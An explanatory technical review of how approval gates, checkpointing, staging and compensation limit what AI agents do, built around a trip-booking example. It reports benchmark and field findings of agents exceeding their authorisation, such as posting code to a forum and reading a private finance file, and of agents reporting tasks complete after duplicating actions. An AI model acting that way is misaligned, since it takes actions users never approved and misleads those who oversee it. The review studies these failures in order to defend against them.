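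A copy works well for code, because a program usually behaves the same way in a duplicate folder, but it is much less useful for dealings with other people. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 38 templates for imitation services, covering 22 kinds of application, to watch agents without touching real accounts. They acknowledge that this environment can't reproduce some features of a live organisation, such as informal permissions, interface faults, or changes that other people make at the same time. Similarly, an imitation airline can accept a practice booking but can't show the agent whether six seats to Porto are still on sale.

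Applied to the steps in the trip example, the three methods compare as follows.

| Step | Instruction only | Tools for changes withheld | Isolated copy without network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare lookup | The travel sites receive it | The travel sites receive it | The agent reads saved or invented fares |
| Flight hold and hotel reservation | They go out if the model disregards or loses the instruction | They go out if the developer has left the booking tool available | Only an imitation service receives them |
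| Message to the guests | It goes out under the same conditions | It goes out if the developer has left the messaging tool available | It stays in the copy |
| Access token | The software may store one | The software may store one, because reading the account can require it | The copy holds no working token unless somebody put one there |

In every column, getting current fares requires some contact with the outside world. A developer who wants the approver to see a real price could withhold the booking and messaging tools and allow only the fare queries that the user has agreed to in advance.

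### How often agents exceed their permission

Enforcement matters more if agents often overstep when nothing prevents it. To measure how often they do, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised and turned them into 286 tasks, partly by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the instruction does not authorise. Four models each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

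A run counts as out of authorization if the agent performs any action on that task's list, even if it does no harm. In one case, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. It completes the task but exceeds its authority, because the user never agreed to a post.

Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 percent across the four models but differed by less than two percentage points across the three harnesses. The harness mattered more for some models than for others, and GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of its runs in OpenAI's harness but 18.9 percent in Anthropic's. The overall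 rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent).

These figures cover agents exceeding their authority at any point, including after they finish the task, not just before an approval gate. The test environment deliberately leaves the unauthorised actions technically possible, and the tasks do not warn the agent against the listed action. The result therefore shows how well models infer the limits of a request, but provides little evidence of how often they would disobey an explicit order to wait for approval.

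Zhang and colleagues generalise too far from their test when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures, each task contains some pressure to overstep, and 118 of the 286 include malicious material, so ordinary errands are probably safer. However, the test misses any unauthorised action that isn't on a task's list, and its runs last only about five minutes, so it can't detect problems that develop over days. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts on authorisation matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 100 cases.

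In the test's matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent of the time when someone had planted malicious instructions. One ordinary pressure is having so much material that an early detail about the limits gets blurred or lost. Something similar happened with Yue's inbox, where protection against attackers would not have helped.

A read-only planning mode would also fail to prevent some violations. In one task, the user asks for a sales target that should be in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running processes, searched the home folder outside the workspace and read a private finance file. Withholding the editing tools would not have prevented any of these steps, but an isolated copy without the private file would have prevented the last one.

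Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Asking may still not cause the better behaviour, because an agent may ask more readily in situations where it would have been careful anyway. The simulated user was also always available and consistently refused unauthorised proposals, which a busy person might not do. But the result gives developers a reason to let agents ask questions during planning, as the planning phase in Liu and colleagues' tests does.

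### What user complaints can show

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated work in ways that users didn't expect. The descriptions came from 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 categories.

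In 276 of the descriptions (4.2 percent), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking for confirmation. In another 52 (0.8 percent), the agent went beyond its assigned role. In the example for this category, the user wanted only recommendations, but the agent moved from planning into execution and began rewriting the text. The category also covers other ways of leaving a role, so fewer than 52 descriptions may involve that move. In a much larger group of 763 descriptions (11.5 percent), the agent departed from the expected course of the work, for instance from a plan the user had already approved. An approved plan constrains the agent only if the software checks later actions against it.

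These percentages are shares of complaints, not of tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks the people on Reddit gave their agents, so 4.2 percent can't be read as the chance that an agent will act without asking. People also tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and the communities lean heavily towards programming. The language model missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers identified in a test sample. People also can't complain about unauthorised actions they never notice, and participants in a later survey considered acting without confirmation both serious and hard to notice.

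That survey shows how far complaints can differ from experience. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 regular users of agents short descriptions of failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking of failure categories on Reddit was practically uncorrelated with the ranking in the survey. For example, giving in to a user against the evidence made up only 1.4 percent of the failures described on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 participants asked about it had experienced it. With only 14 to 17 people per category, the survey can't supply reliable rates either.

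Participants who had experienced a failure also described how they would prevent another. Changes to the agent's instructions were the most common remedy, making up 36 percent of the measures they proposed. One participant, for example, now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope. When an agent had exceeded its authority, participants also proposed changing its permissions, which the software can enforce even after the instructions have dropped out of the context window.

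## What happens to earlier steps when a run pauses for approval and resumes?

Agent software usually stops while it waits for a person, because the answer may take days and the computer may restart in the meantime. Before stopping, it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the run's state. When the answer arrives, the software loads the checkpoint and continues the run.

The trip agent's checkpoint would contain its conversation with the user and the fares it found, but not the hotel's records. If the software repeats the reservation step after loading the checkpoint, the hotel receives a second request. This can easily happen because a run often restarts from before the point where it stopped.

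### Where a LangGraph run restarts

LangGraph, an agent-building framework from the company LangChain, divides a workflow into pieces of code called nodes. One node might look up fares and another ask for approval. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a node pauses by calling a function named "interrupt" with a question for the person. LangGraph saves the run's state, passes the question to the developer's application and waits indefinitely. To continue, the application starts the run again with the person's answer.

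LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that LangGraph resumes by restarting the interrupted node from its beginning rather than from the line where it paused, although it also describes the technique as resuming "exactly where it left off", even a week later. When the code reaches the interrupt again, the function returns the person's answer instead of pausing. Any code before the interrupt in that node therefore runs once before the person decides and again after they answer.

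A refusal also restarts the node. Suppose the trip agent's developer had put the hotel reservation and the approval request in the same node. The software would reserve a room at 09:10 and ask for approval at 09:25. When the person refused at 11:00, the node would start again and reserve a second room before it processed the refusal. Cancelling both rooms would cost 120 euros instead of 60.

### A record created twice

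One of LangChain's examples of a mistake is a node that writes an audit log entry and then asks for approval. With the times from the trip example, it would run as follows.

1. At 09:25 the node creates a record with the status "pending approval".
2. The node asks for approval, and LangGraph saves the state and stops.
3. At 11:00 the person answers, and LangGraph starts the node again.
4. The node creates a second record, also marked "pending approval".
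5. The interrupt returns the answer, and the node finishes.

The log now shows two approval requests, although the person saw only one. LangChain documents three fixes: moving the side effect after the request, putting it in a separate node, or making it idempotent. The idempotent version updates the existing record and creates one only if none exists. The separate node can come before or after the approval, and its position matters.

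| Where the software creates the record | Records after a refusal | Records after an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request, in the same node | 2 | 2 |
| After the request, only if the person approves | 0 | 1 |
| In a later node that runs only after approval | 0 | 1 |
| In an earlier node | 1 | 1 |
| Before the request, but idempotently | 1 | 1 |

All the repairs prevent the duplicate, but the last two still create the record before anyone approves or refuses the request. That is fine for an audit log, which should probably show refused requests too, but not for a hotel reservation. If a developer moves the reservation to an earlier node, the workflow no longer books the room twice, but it still books it before anyone has approved the booking.

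The restart surprises developers. On LangChain's forum, Anthony, in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, describes duplicate log lines and asks whether a node can detect that it is resuming. The reply says there is no supported way to do this and calls re-running "the contract". It recommends splitting the node, which Anthony's team decided to do. It also suggests saving a marker in the workflow's state that the work is done. The marker probably won't work within a single node, because LangGraph normally saves a node's state changes when the node finishes, and a paused node hasn't finished.

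A node that asks several questions restarts after each answer, so code before the first of three questions runs four times. LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node asks about the hotel only if the room costs more than 200 euros, and then asks about the flights. The person approves a room at 210 euros, but the price falls to 190 euros before the node restarts, so the node skips the hotel question. The flight question is now first, and it receives the "yes" meant for the hotel. For this reason, LangChain warns developers not to skip questions conditionally.

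### Pauses and crashes

LangGraph can also avoid repeating individual operations within a node. If a developer wraps an operation in a "task", LangGraph saves the result and, when the node restarts, uses it instead of running the task again. A task that started but did not finish runs again.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this with simple programs in place of a language model. In LangGraph 1.2.9, finished tasks did not run again after a pause for approval, but they did after a crash, even when LangGraph had already saved their results. A workflow that resumes safely after approval can therefore still repeat a payment if the computer fails afterwards.

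Other frameworks resume differently. According to CrewAI's documentation, a run resumes "without re-running completed work", but when Khan restored a CrewAI checkpoint after a crash, a completed step ran again. The run's own data showed the step happening once, and the duplicate appeared only in a separate count of outside effects. LlamaIndex Workflows has a waiting method that repeats earlier code in the same step, and its documentation advises making that code safe to repeat. Developers who move a workflow between frameworks get no warning that resuming works differently.

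Runs were more reliable while waiting for approval. Khan also killed the process during this wait in each of the three tested frameworks that can pause for a person. The pending request survived every time, and no earlier effect happened twice.

### How idempotency keys work

If a request may go out twice, the software can send an idempotency key with it. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. The payment company Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and reports an error if they differ, which catches a key mistakenly reused for a different payment.

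Stripe may delete an idempotency key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with the same key as new. Suppose a node charges a deposit, asks for approval and gets an answer 30 hours later. The restarted node sends the charge again with the same key, and if Stripe has deleted that key, the customer may pay twice. A developer can avoid this by moving the charge out of that node or by making the approval request expire before the key does.

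The software also has to produce the same key both times, which is harder when a language model writes the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time slot:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and almost any change to the input changes the code. If the model first writes "two rooms, quiet if possible" and later "two quiet rooms, please", the hotel receives two different keys and may make two reservations. The key also changes, even if the wording is identical, when the second request falls in a later time slot, as it would after a 95-minute wait with hourly slots.

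*Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected fields instead, and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. If those fields are the hotel, the dates and the guest's name, rewording the message doesn't change the key. But someone who wants a second room for the same guest and dates gets the first reservation back. Saving a key in the checkpoint before the first attempt avoids both problems, if the software reuses that key and doesn't let the model write a new one.

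### When a run stops before recording an effect

Suppose the person approves the trip, the agent pays for it, and the computer fails before the software records the payment. The latest checkpoint shows the trip as approved but unpaid, so the resumed run pays again. If the software instead recorded the payment before making it, a failure between the two steps would leave a record of a payment that never happened, and the resumed run would skip the payment.

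*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) tested what happens when an agent returns to a checkpoint from before an irreversible action. The tests used Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and simulated services, including a bank that detects duplicates by their reference numbers. Restoring the checkpoint led to duplicate actions in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without a restore. After a restore, the model writes the request again and may invent a new reference number, in which case the bank treats the second transfer as a separate one. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. Ten trials with one model are enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate how common it is.

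Agents are better at avoiding duplicate actions when they know that something went wrong. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services. Most runs included a fault, such as a request that timed out. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. The instructions told the models to perform every action exactly once, which especially helped the weaker ones. An agent restored from an old checkpoint may have less reason to check, because it has lost its record of the first attempt.

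Checking also fails if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the booking, finds nothing and sends another request, and then both arrive. The same six models produced duplicates in 56 percent of these cases. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Without that limit, an agent that finds no booking can't tell whether the first request was lost or is just slow, so sending another may create a duplicate and not sending one may leave the booking unmade.

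Waiting before checking helps but takes time. With simulated delays of up to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84 percent of runs, and runs averaged 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys and the software attached them automatically, the figures were 94 percent and 1.5 minutes. In a broader comparison of four models, offering keys for every action that needed them reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28 to 4 percent.

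These results are compatible with the 10 duplicates in 10 trials because only Li's agents could still see the key from their first attempt. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request produced a duplicate. Zheng and colleagues' agents had been restored to a point before the first attempt. The key therefore has to be stored somewhere that a restore doesn't erase.

The person who approved the action may not learn about the duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs where they had duplicated something.

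### Approvals that reappear

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval. If the checkpoint was saved after the person approved the action but before the agent took it, the approval appears unused in the restored run, even though the action has already happened. Zheng and colleagues state that a used approval must stay used after a restore. In their tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one again, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals, as in Santos-Grueiro's design, rejected it.

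Software that can obtain a fresh token for the same approval can repeat an action even if each token works only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that the issuer must keep a lasting record of the authorised action, the person's confirmation and how many executions remain. Approval to buy one trip would then allow only one purchase, however many tokens the software requested.

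Zheng and colleagues also propose recording irreversible actions in a log kept outside the agent's own state. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the software would return the old result. Otherwise, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run. They have not built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

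Changing an earlier answer can also fail. In LangGraph 1.2.9, Khan returned to an answered approval request and gave a different answer. LangGraph saved the new answer but followed the old one in all 40 runs with each of two Claude models. In a pilot run, the tool also acted a second time on the first answer. Someone who goes back to change a "yes" to a "no" could therefore trigger the approved action again.

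### What to check before continuing

An approval may become outdated before it is used. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that returns to an approved version of a document after a later edit fails a check. The agent may continue from that version only if the approval still applies. Otherwise, the software should stop or ask for a review.

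*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how saved information can become outdated while a run waits for approval. A checkpoint may list the current employees who should receive a confidential file, and one of them may have since left the company. Company policy may have changed, or a name in the saved state may now refer to a different object. The paper's review of 12 systems found no general mechanism for rechecking such facts when a run resumes. For the trip, the software would need to check at least the price, the flight hold and whether the approver still has authority to spend the money.

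Ordinary words can hide some of these dependencies. In 1,735 test runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". If the trip agent notes on Monday that the flight hold "expires tomorrow" and the run resumes on Tuesday afternoon, the note seems to mean Wednesday, but the hold ended at 09:05 on Tuesday. Wu and colleagues recommend saving concrete values, here the date and time the hold expires.

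## Can effects be held back until the human decides?

A resumed run can book a second hotel room because the first reservation reached the hotel before the person had answered. Software can avoid this by staging effects, which means recording them but not releasing them until the person approves. If the person refuses, no outside party has to undo anything. Staging works well for file changes and for messages that need no reply. It works badly for steps such as reservations, because the agent often needs the other side's reply before it can continue.

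### How staging works

If the trip agent also keeps the group's budget in a spreadsheet, staging lets it update the spreadsheet and write messages to the guests before approval without affecting anyone.

1. The agent requests a change to the spreadsheet. The software makes the change in a private duplicate, called a shadow copy. If the agent opens the spreadsheet again, it gets the changed version, while everyone else still sees the original.
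2. The agent requests a message to the guests. The software stores it in a list of unsent actions, called an outbox, and returns a note that the message is queued.
3. When the agent has finished, the software closes the set of effects, so the agent can't add another while the person is deciding.
4. The person reviews the new budget and the queued message together, and approves or refuses them.
5. After an approval, the software updates the real spreadsheet and sends the message. After a refusal, it deletes both.

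A gate on every tool call would have interrupted the person twice and made them judge the budget before seeing the message. With staging, the agent can finish preparing and present the complete result, as it does with a pull request.

Deleting the staged effects doesn't remove them from the agent's memory. The conversation still contains the refused message, and the agent may build on it later. Sun and colleagues address this with a system that accepts an agent's changes only after automatic checks and keeps failed attempts out of the agent's memory. After a human refusal, though, the agent should probably remember that the person said no.

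### Atomix: execute, seal, check and settle

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, holds back emails but lets reservations go out. It separates running a tool from settling its effects, which means releasing or cancelling them. While the agent works, a small piece of code for each tool, called an adapter, records what the tool reads and may change. Atomix then seals the group of steps, checks whether earlier work on the same resources has finished, and settles the group's effects.

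The check on earlier work matters when several agents share something. Suppose one agent is cancelling an online order while another is changing its delivery address. If both read the order before either changes it, the shop may end up with a new address on a cancelled order. Atomix gives each group of steps a number that fixes its place in line. For each resource it also keeps a marker, called a frontier, that shows how far earlier work on that resource has been settled. A group T with the number e(T) can settle only if

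frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

If an earlier group has changed something that T read, Atomix aborts T and reruns it with the new information. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated four agents making conflicting changes to the same order. Locking the order separately for each call left an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, while Atomix left none in 100 runs.

A developer can add a final check that runs just before Atomix settles a group, and that check could be a human decision. Mohammadi and colleagues intended it for automatic validation, which is much faster than a person. If the trip waits for a decision from 09:25 to 11:00, later work on the same hotel reservation can't settle either, although work on other resources can. Atomix looks for outdated information before it runs this check and counts only changes made through Atomix, so it would not detect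 the hotel raising its price at 10:00.

Without such a check, Atomix commits effects even when they are invalid. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 groups with invalid contents, it committed all 22 without a check and none with one.

### Cordon: prepare, validate and commit

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, also checks whether the steps are acceptable in combination. Their main example is an agent that investigates a service outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and drafts a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is routine, but together they could send the key to everyone in the channel.

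In the prepare phase, Cordon stages the note and the Slack message. It also gives every result an identifier and records which later results, changes and messages derive from it, a record Chen and colleagues call the lineage. In the example, the lineage leads from the log to the summary to the message.

In the validate phase, Cordon checks the lineage, the staged changes and the agent's permissions together. It looks for any path from a secret to a destination not authorized to receive it, and for sensitive files that the agent changed based on untrusted material. An action that needs human approval stays in the outbox until the person decides.

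To commit, Cordon writes a list of the staged changes, deletions and messages. It copies the files into the user's workspace only if they still match this list, and then releases the messages. If validation fails, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

The lineage could also help a human approver. Someone who reads only the finished Slack message may not recognize a secret that the agent has reworded or encoded. Chen and colleagues point out that filters that scan outgoing text have the same weakness. An approval screen could use the lineage to warn that the message derives from a log containing a key.

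### The email test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix holds back emails, again comparing it with their own simplified versions of other methods. They built a workflow that sends email to a test server and interrupted it in five ways: a tool failed, the agent abandoned a speculative branch, information the agent had read became outdated, the group failed a final check, or time ran out. Each interruption occurred 100 times per method, so each method had 500 emails to stop.

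| Method | Emails that went out, of 500 | When they went out |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 500 | After every kind of interruption |
| Compensation | 400 | After every kind except the veto |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 | Abandoned branch, outdated information, timeout |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix | 0 | |
| Try-Confirm/Cancel, set up for email | 0 | |
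| Locks with a log and rollback, set up for email | 0 | |

Compensation did badly because nobody can unsend an email. Checkpoint replay restores the workflow and retries it, which can send the same email again. Every method delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything.

The veto is the interruption most like a human refusal, and the methods hardly differed in how they handled it. Only the version without protection sent any emails after a veto. The other methods probably did well because the veto came before the email was due. In the refused trip, the message to the guests went out ten minutes before the gate, and compensation would not have prevented that. The test is therefore good evidence that Atomix holds emails back when something goes wrong, but weaker evidence about refusals.

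Two older methods, locks and Try-Confirm/Cancel, matched Atomix once Mohammadi and colleagues had set them up for email. In a separate test, when they set up Try-Confirm/Cancel only for the database, every abandoned branch sent its email. They argue that the advantage of Atomix is less work for developers. By their count, it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 for locks and 50 for Try-Confirm/Cancel.

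### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent does something harmful during a plausible task. They combined five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defense, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters. The risks included changing sensitive files, sending secrets out and deleting many files at once.

An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45 workflows. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with adapters they modeled on the existing defenses. Cordon stopped the action before commit in all 45 workflows, while the adapters stopped it before commit in 14, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26.

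Staging can catch changes that aren't visible in the request to run a command. In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a helper command that looks routine but adds data to the settings for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. Cordon runs the command on a shadow copy, finds the altered settings file and discards it.

The comparison favors Cordon in two ways. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that Cordon's rules address, so a perfect score is less surprising. They also matched each workflow with only one kind of defense, whereas a careful company would combine several. The result shows that checking staged effects can catch problems that single defenses miss, but it doesn't measure how often Cordon would stop harmful actions in ordinary use.

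Staging doesn't seem to interfere with harmless tasks. On part of one standard benchmark, the agent scored 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. On part of another, it scored 100 percent with or without Cordon.

It may also reduce the number of approval prompts. When the risky workflows ran with every request approved, they produced 45 requests, an average of one per workflow. But these tasks took only 31 seconds on average, including the wait for approval, so the test didn't measure what happens to staged effects when a person takes hours to answer.

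### Holding by effect or by confidence

Developers could instead let an agent act early when it is confident that the action is right. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with deciding which actions to hold based on their effects. The system speeds up agents by predicting the next tool call from similar past calls. It can run a predicted call immediately or wait until the model confirms it.

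The simulation used streams of 400 calls, about 45 percent of which went to tools with irreversible effects, such as transferring money. The prediction was always the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now wanted something different, such as a transfer to another person.

| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions per stream |
|---|---|
| Run every predicted call | 124 |
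| Run irreversible calls only when confidence is high | 40 |
| Hold every irreversible call until the model confirms it | 0 |

The last result follows from the rule itself, since software that never runs an irreversible prediction can't run a wrong one. The simulation is more useful for showing that the rule delayed about 41 correct calls per stream. It also shows that confidence is a weak safeguard, since the confidence rule let through about 70 irreversible calls, 40 of which were wrong.

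A wrong prediction can look almost exactly like a correct one. For example, a request to pay one friend closely resembles a request to pay another. In Song and colleagues' tests with real model outputs, some wrong predictions had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1.

Their rule makes calls wait for the model rather than a person, but the same argument applies to an agent that predicts what its user will approve. Someone who has approved nine similar payments may still refuse the tenth. But the rule would not fully protect the trip, because it lets calls run early if software can compensate for them. A developer could reasonably allow the hotel reservation on that basis, despite its 60-euro fee.

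### Bypasses and wrong labels

Staging, like a gate, can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as an email that the agent sends with a shell command. Mohammadi and colleagues state that Atomix gives no protection against such bypasses. Cordon blocks network access by default, which prevents some of them, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still not detect everything that a plugin or an outside service does. Cordon also blocks some unsupported operations but only records others, which doesn't stop their effects. Its shadow copies can have gaps too, because its snapshots save time by leaving out folders such as .git, which holds a programming project's history, so Cordon may miss changes there.

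The software also depends on correct labels. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials with each type. Giving effects the wrong class let 17 irreversible actions out. Listing too few of the resources a tool touches caused 66 conflicts between agents. Listing too many caused neither problem, although it can make agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

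These results suggest that developers should choose the stricter label when in doubt. That isn't always practical. If a developer labels a reservation as irreversible, Atomix holds it back and the agent never gets a confirmation number. This gives developers a reason to choose the weaker label for exactly the steps that affect other people. Careful review can help, and there is little to review, since the labels and related code for all 20 of Atomix's adapters total 331 lines.

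### What withholding can enforce in theory

Computer scientists have studied what such software can achieve even if it has no bugs. They describe a program's behavior as a sequence of actions, and a rule as a test that each sequence passes or fails.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. An approval gate that lets every step through until the purchase works in much the same way. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where nothing that happens later can repair a violation. For a rule P, a sequence σ and any longer sequence σ′ that begins with σ, this means:

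if σ violates P, then σ′ violates P

"No purchase without earlier approval" is a safety property because once an agent buys a trip without permission, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A gate can enforce this rule, and it did so for the refused trip.

The user might also want a broader rule that the agent reserves a hotel only as part of a trip the user approves. This rule isn't a safety property, because an approval at 11:00 would repair the violation caused by the reservation at 09:10. A monitor that can only allow actions or stop the agent has to choose at 09:10. If it allows the reservation and the user then refuses the trip, the rule stays broken. If it stops the agent, it may prevent a trip the user would have approved.

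*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors, called edit automata, that can also suppress an action and insert it again later. Such a monitor could hold the reservation at 09:10 and release it only after the user approves. The paper's example is a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. The monitor releases "take" and "pay" only as a pair, so no customer takes apples without paying or pays without getting any.

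Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any rule of this kind, as long as a computer can determine whether a given sequence obeys it. The automaton works much like an outbox, holding back all actions until the whole sequence so far obeys the rule and then releasing them.

The proof assumes that the monitor observes and controls every relevant action. It also assumes that held actions still work when the monitor releases them, but real services can accept one held action and reject the next.

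The theory doesn't cover some rules. A user may want the travel sites to learn nothing about the trip, but a monitor can't check this by looking at one sequence of actions. As Schneider explains, whether a run reveals information depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. A query about six seats to Porto reveals the plan because a different plan would have produced a different query.

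A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. This prevents leaks from the file but also blocks harmless messages. Cordon's lineage applies the same idea more selectively, though Chen and colleagues do not claim it proves that no information can leak.

### Steps that need a real reply

Edit automata can hold actions indefinitely because the theory assumes that the program doesn't need their results. That assumption fails for Ligatti and Reddy's example of a program that reads an input and then prints it. A monitor can't hold back the read until it sees the output, because the program has nothing to print until it gets the input.

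Ligatti and Reddy propose a more realistic model in which every action must return a result to the program. Monitors in this model can do more than stop a program, but less than edit automata can. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that these monitors can enforce every safety policy and some other policies. One of Ligatti and Reddy's examples is a simple approval gate. When a program asks to shut down the computer, the monitor shows a confirmation window and allows the shutdown only if the user clicks "OK".

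Agents fall between the two models because they can continue without some results but not others. After asking to send an email, the agent needs only a note that the message is queued. After changing a file, it may need to read the new version, which the shadow copy can supply. But the agent can't use a local copy to find out whether a hotel has a room or to get a valid reservation number.

Ligatti and Reddy leave open how a monitor could know which results a program is waiting for. In Atomix, the developer's labels determine this in advance, so reservations go out before anyone has approved the trip.

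Software could sometimes avoid this by leaving a blank. The agent could write a message to the guests with a space for the reservation number, and after approval the software could make the reservation, fill in the number and send the message. This works if the agent only has to copy the hotel's reply, but not if it has to make a decision based on that reply, for example if the hotel has only three rooms left for six people.

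A message can wait in the outbox if it only announces the dates, but not if it asks the guests which weekend suits them. Staging would have the following results for the refused trip.

| Step | Can the software hold it until the decision? | What remains after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fare lookup | No, the agent needs current fares | The travel sites have the query |
| Flight hold | No, an unsent request doesn't keep any seats | The hold, until the software releases it or it expires |
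| Hotel reservation | Yes, if the agent doesn't need the hotel's reply first | Nothing if held, otherwise the 60-euro fee |
| Message to the guests | Yes, if it only announces the dates | Nothing |
| Access token | Only the stored copy, which the software can delete | The token still works for anyone with another copy, until it expires or the company revokes it |

The developer has a choice only about the hotel. If the software waits for the user's approval before sending the reservation, a refusal costs nothing, but the last room may be gone by then. Sending it immediately secures the room, but a refusal then costs 60 euros. Waiting is probably better when the town has plenty of rooms. On a festival weekend, the user may prefer to risk the fee, and the agent could ask about it before making the reservation.

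## If the human refuses, how much can be undone?

The trip agent's developer made none of its actions wait for approval, so by 11:00 the agent had contacted the airline, the hotel and the guests. After the refusal, the software can try to undo this by restoring a saved state, such as putting a file back as it was, or by compensating, such as cancelling the hotel booking. Restoring works only on things the software controls, and most of the trip's effects are in other people's systems or memories.

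### Restoring a state or compensating for an action

Databases normally undo an unfinished transaction by writing the old values back. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that if another transaction has already read the new values, the database has to abort that transaction too, then any transaction that read its results, and so on. To prevent these cascading aborts, most databases don't let other transactions read a change before it commits.

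That rule suits changes that take milliseconds. In work that takes days, such as a shared design project, it would keep everyone else waiting. Korth and colleagues therefore wanted to let people see unfinished work that could still be withdrawn later. Their method, compensation, counteracts one transaction but leaves in place what others have done since.

Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods. The shop gives a refund or store credit. It doesn't reset its records to the moment before the sale, because that would also erase every later sale. The sale may also have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and whether the shop reverses those effects depends on its policy.

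Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the original transaction. They guarantee only that the records will be consistent afterwards, not that the two outcomes will match. After the agent cancels the hotel, for instance, the user's bookings are in order, but the user has 60 euros less than if the agent had never made the reservation. The same comparison shows whether a preparatory step committed anyone.

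### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave compensation a fixed structure in 1987, which they called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to teams of agents. A saga divides a long job into steps T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensating step C. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

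T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>j−1</sub>, then C<sub>j−1</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

Software can treat a refusal as a failure of the step that needed approval. For the trip, a saga would then do the following:

1. Revoke the access token.
2. Send the guests a correction.
3. Cancel the hotel and pay 60 euros.
4. Release the flight hold.

The fare lookup has no compensating step.

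Undoing steps in reverse order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, but it fails here if the software needs the token to cancel the hotel, because revoking the token first leaves the reservation in place. In Chang and Geng's design, the software records the dependencies between steps and uses them to plan the compensations. A developer could add a rule that the token must stay valid until every cancellation that uses it is complete.

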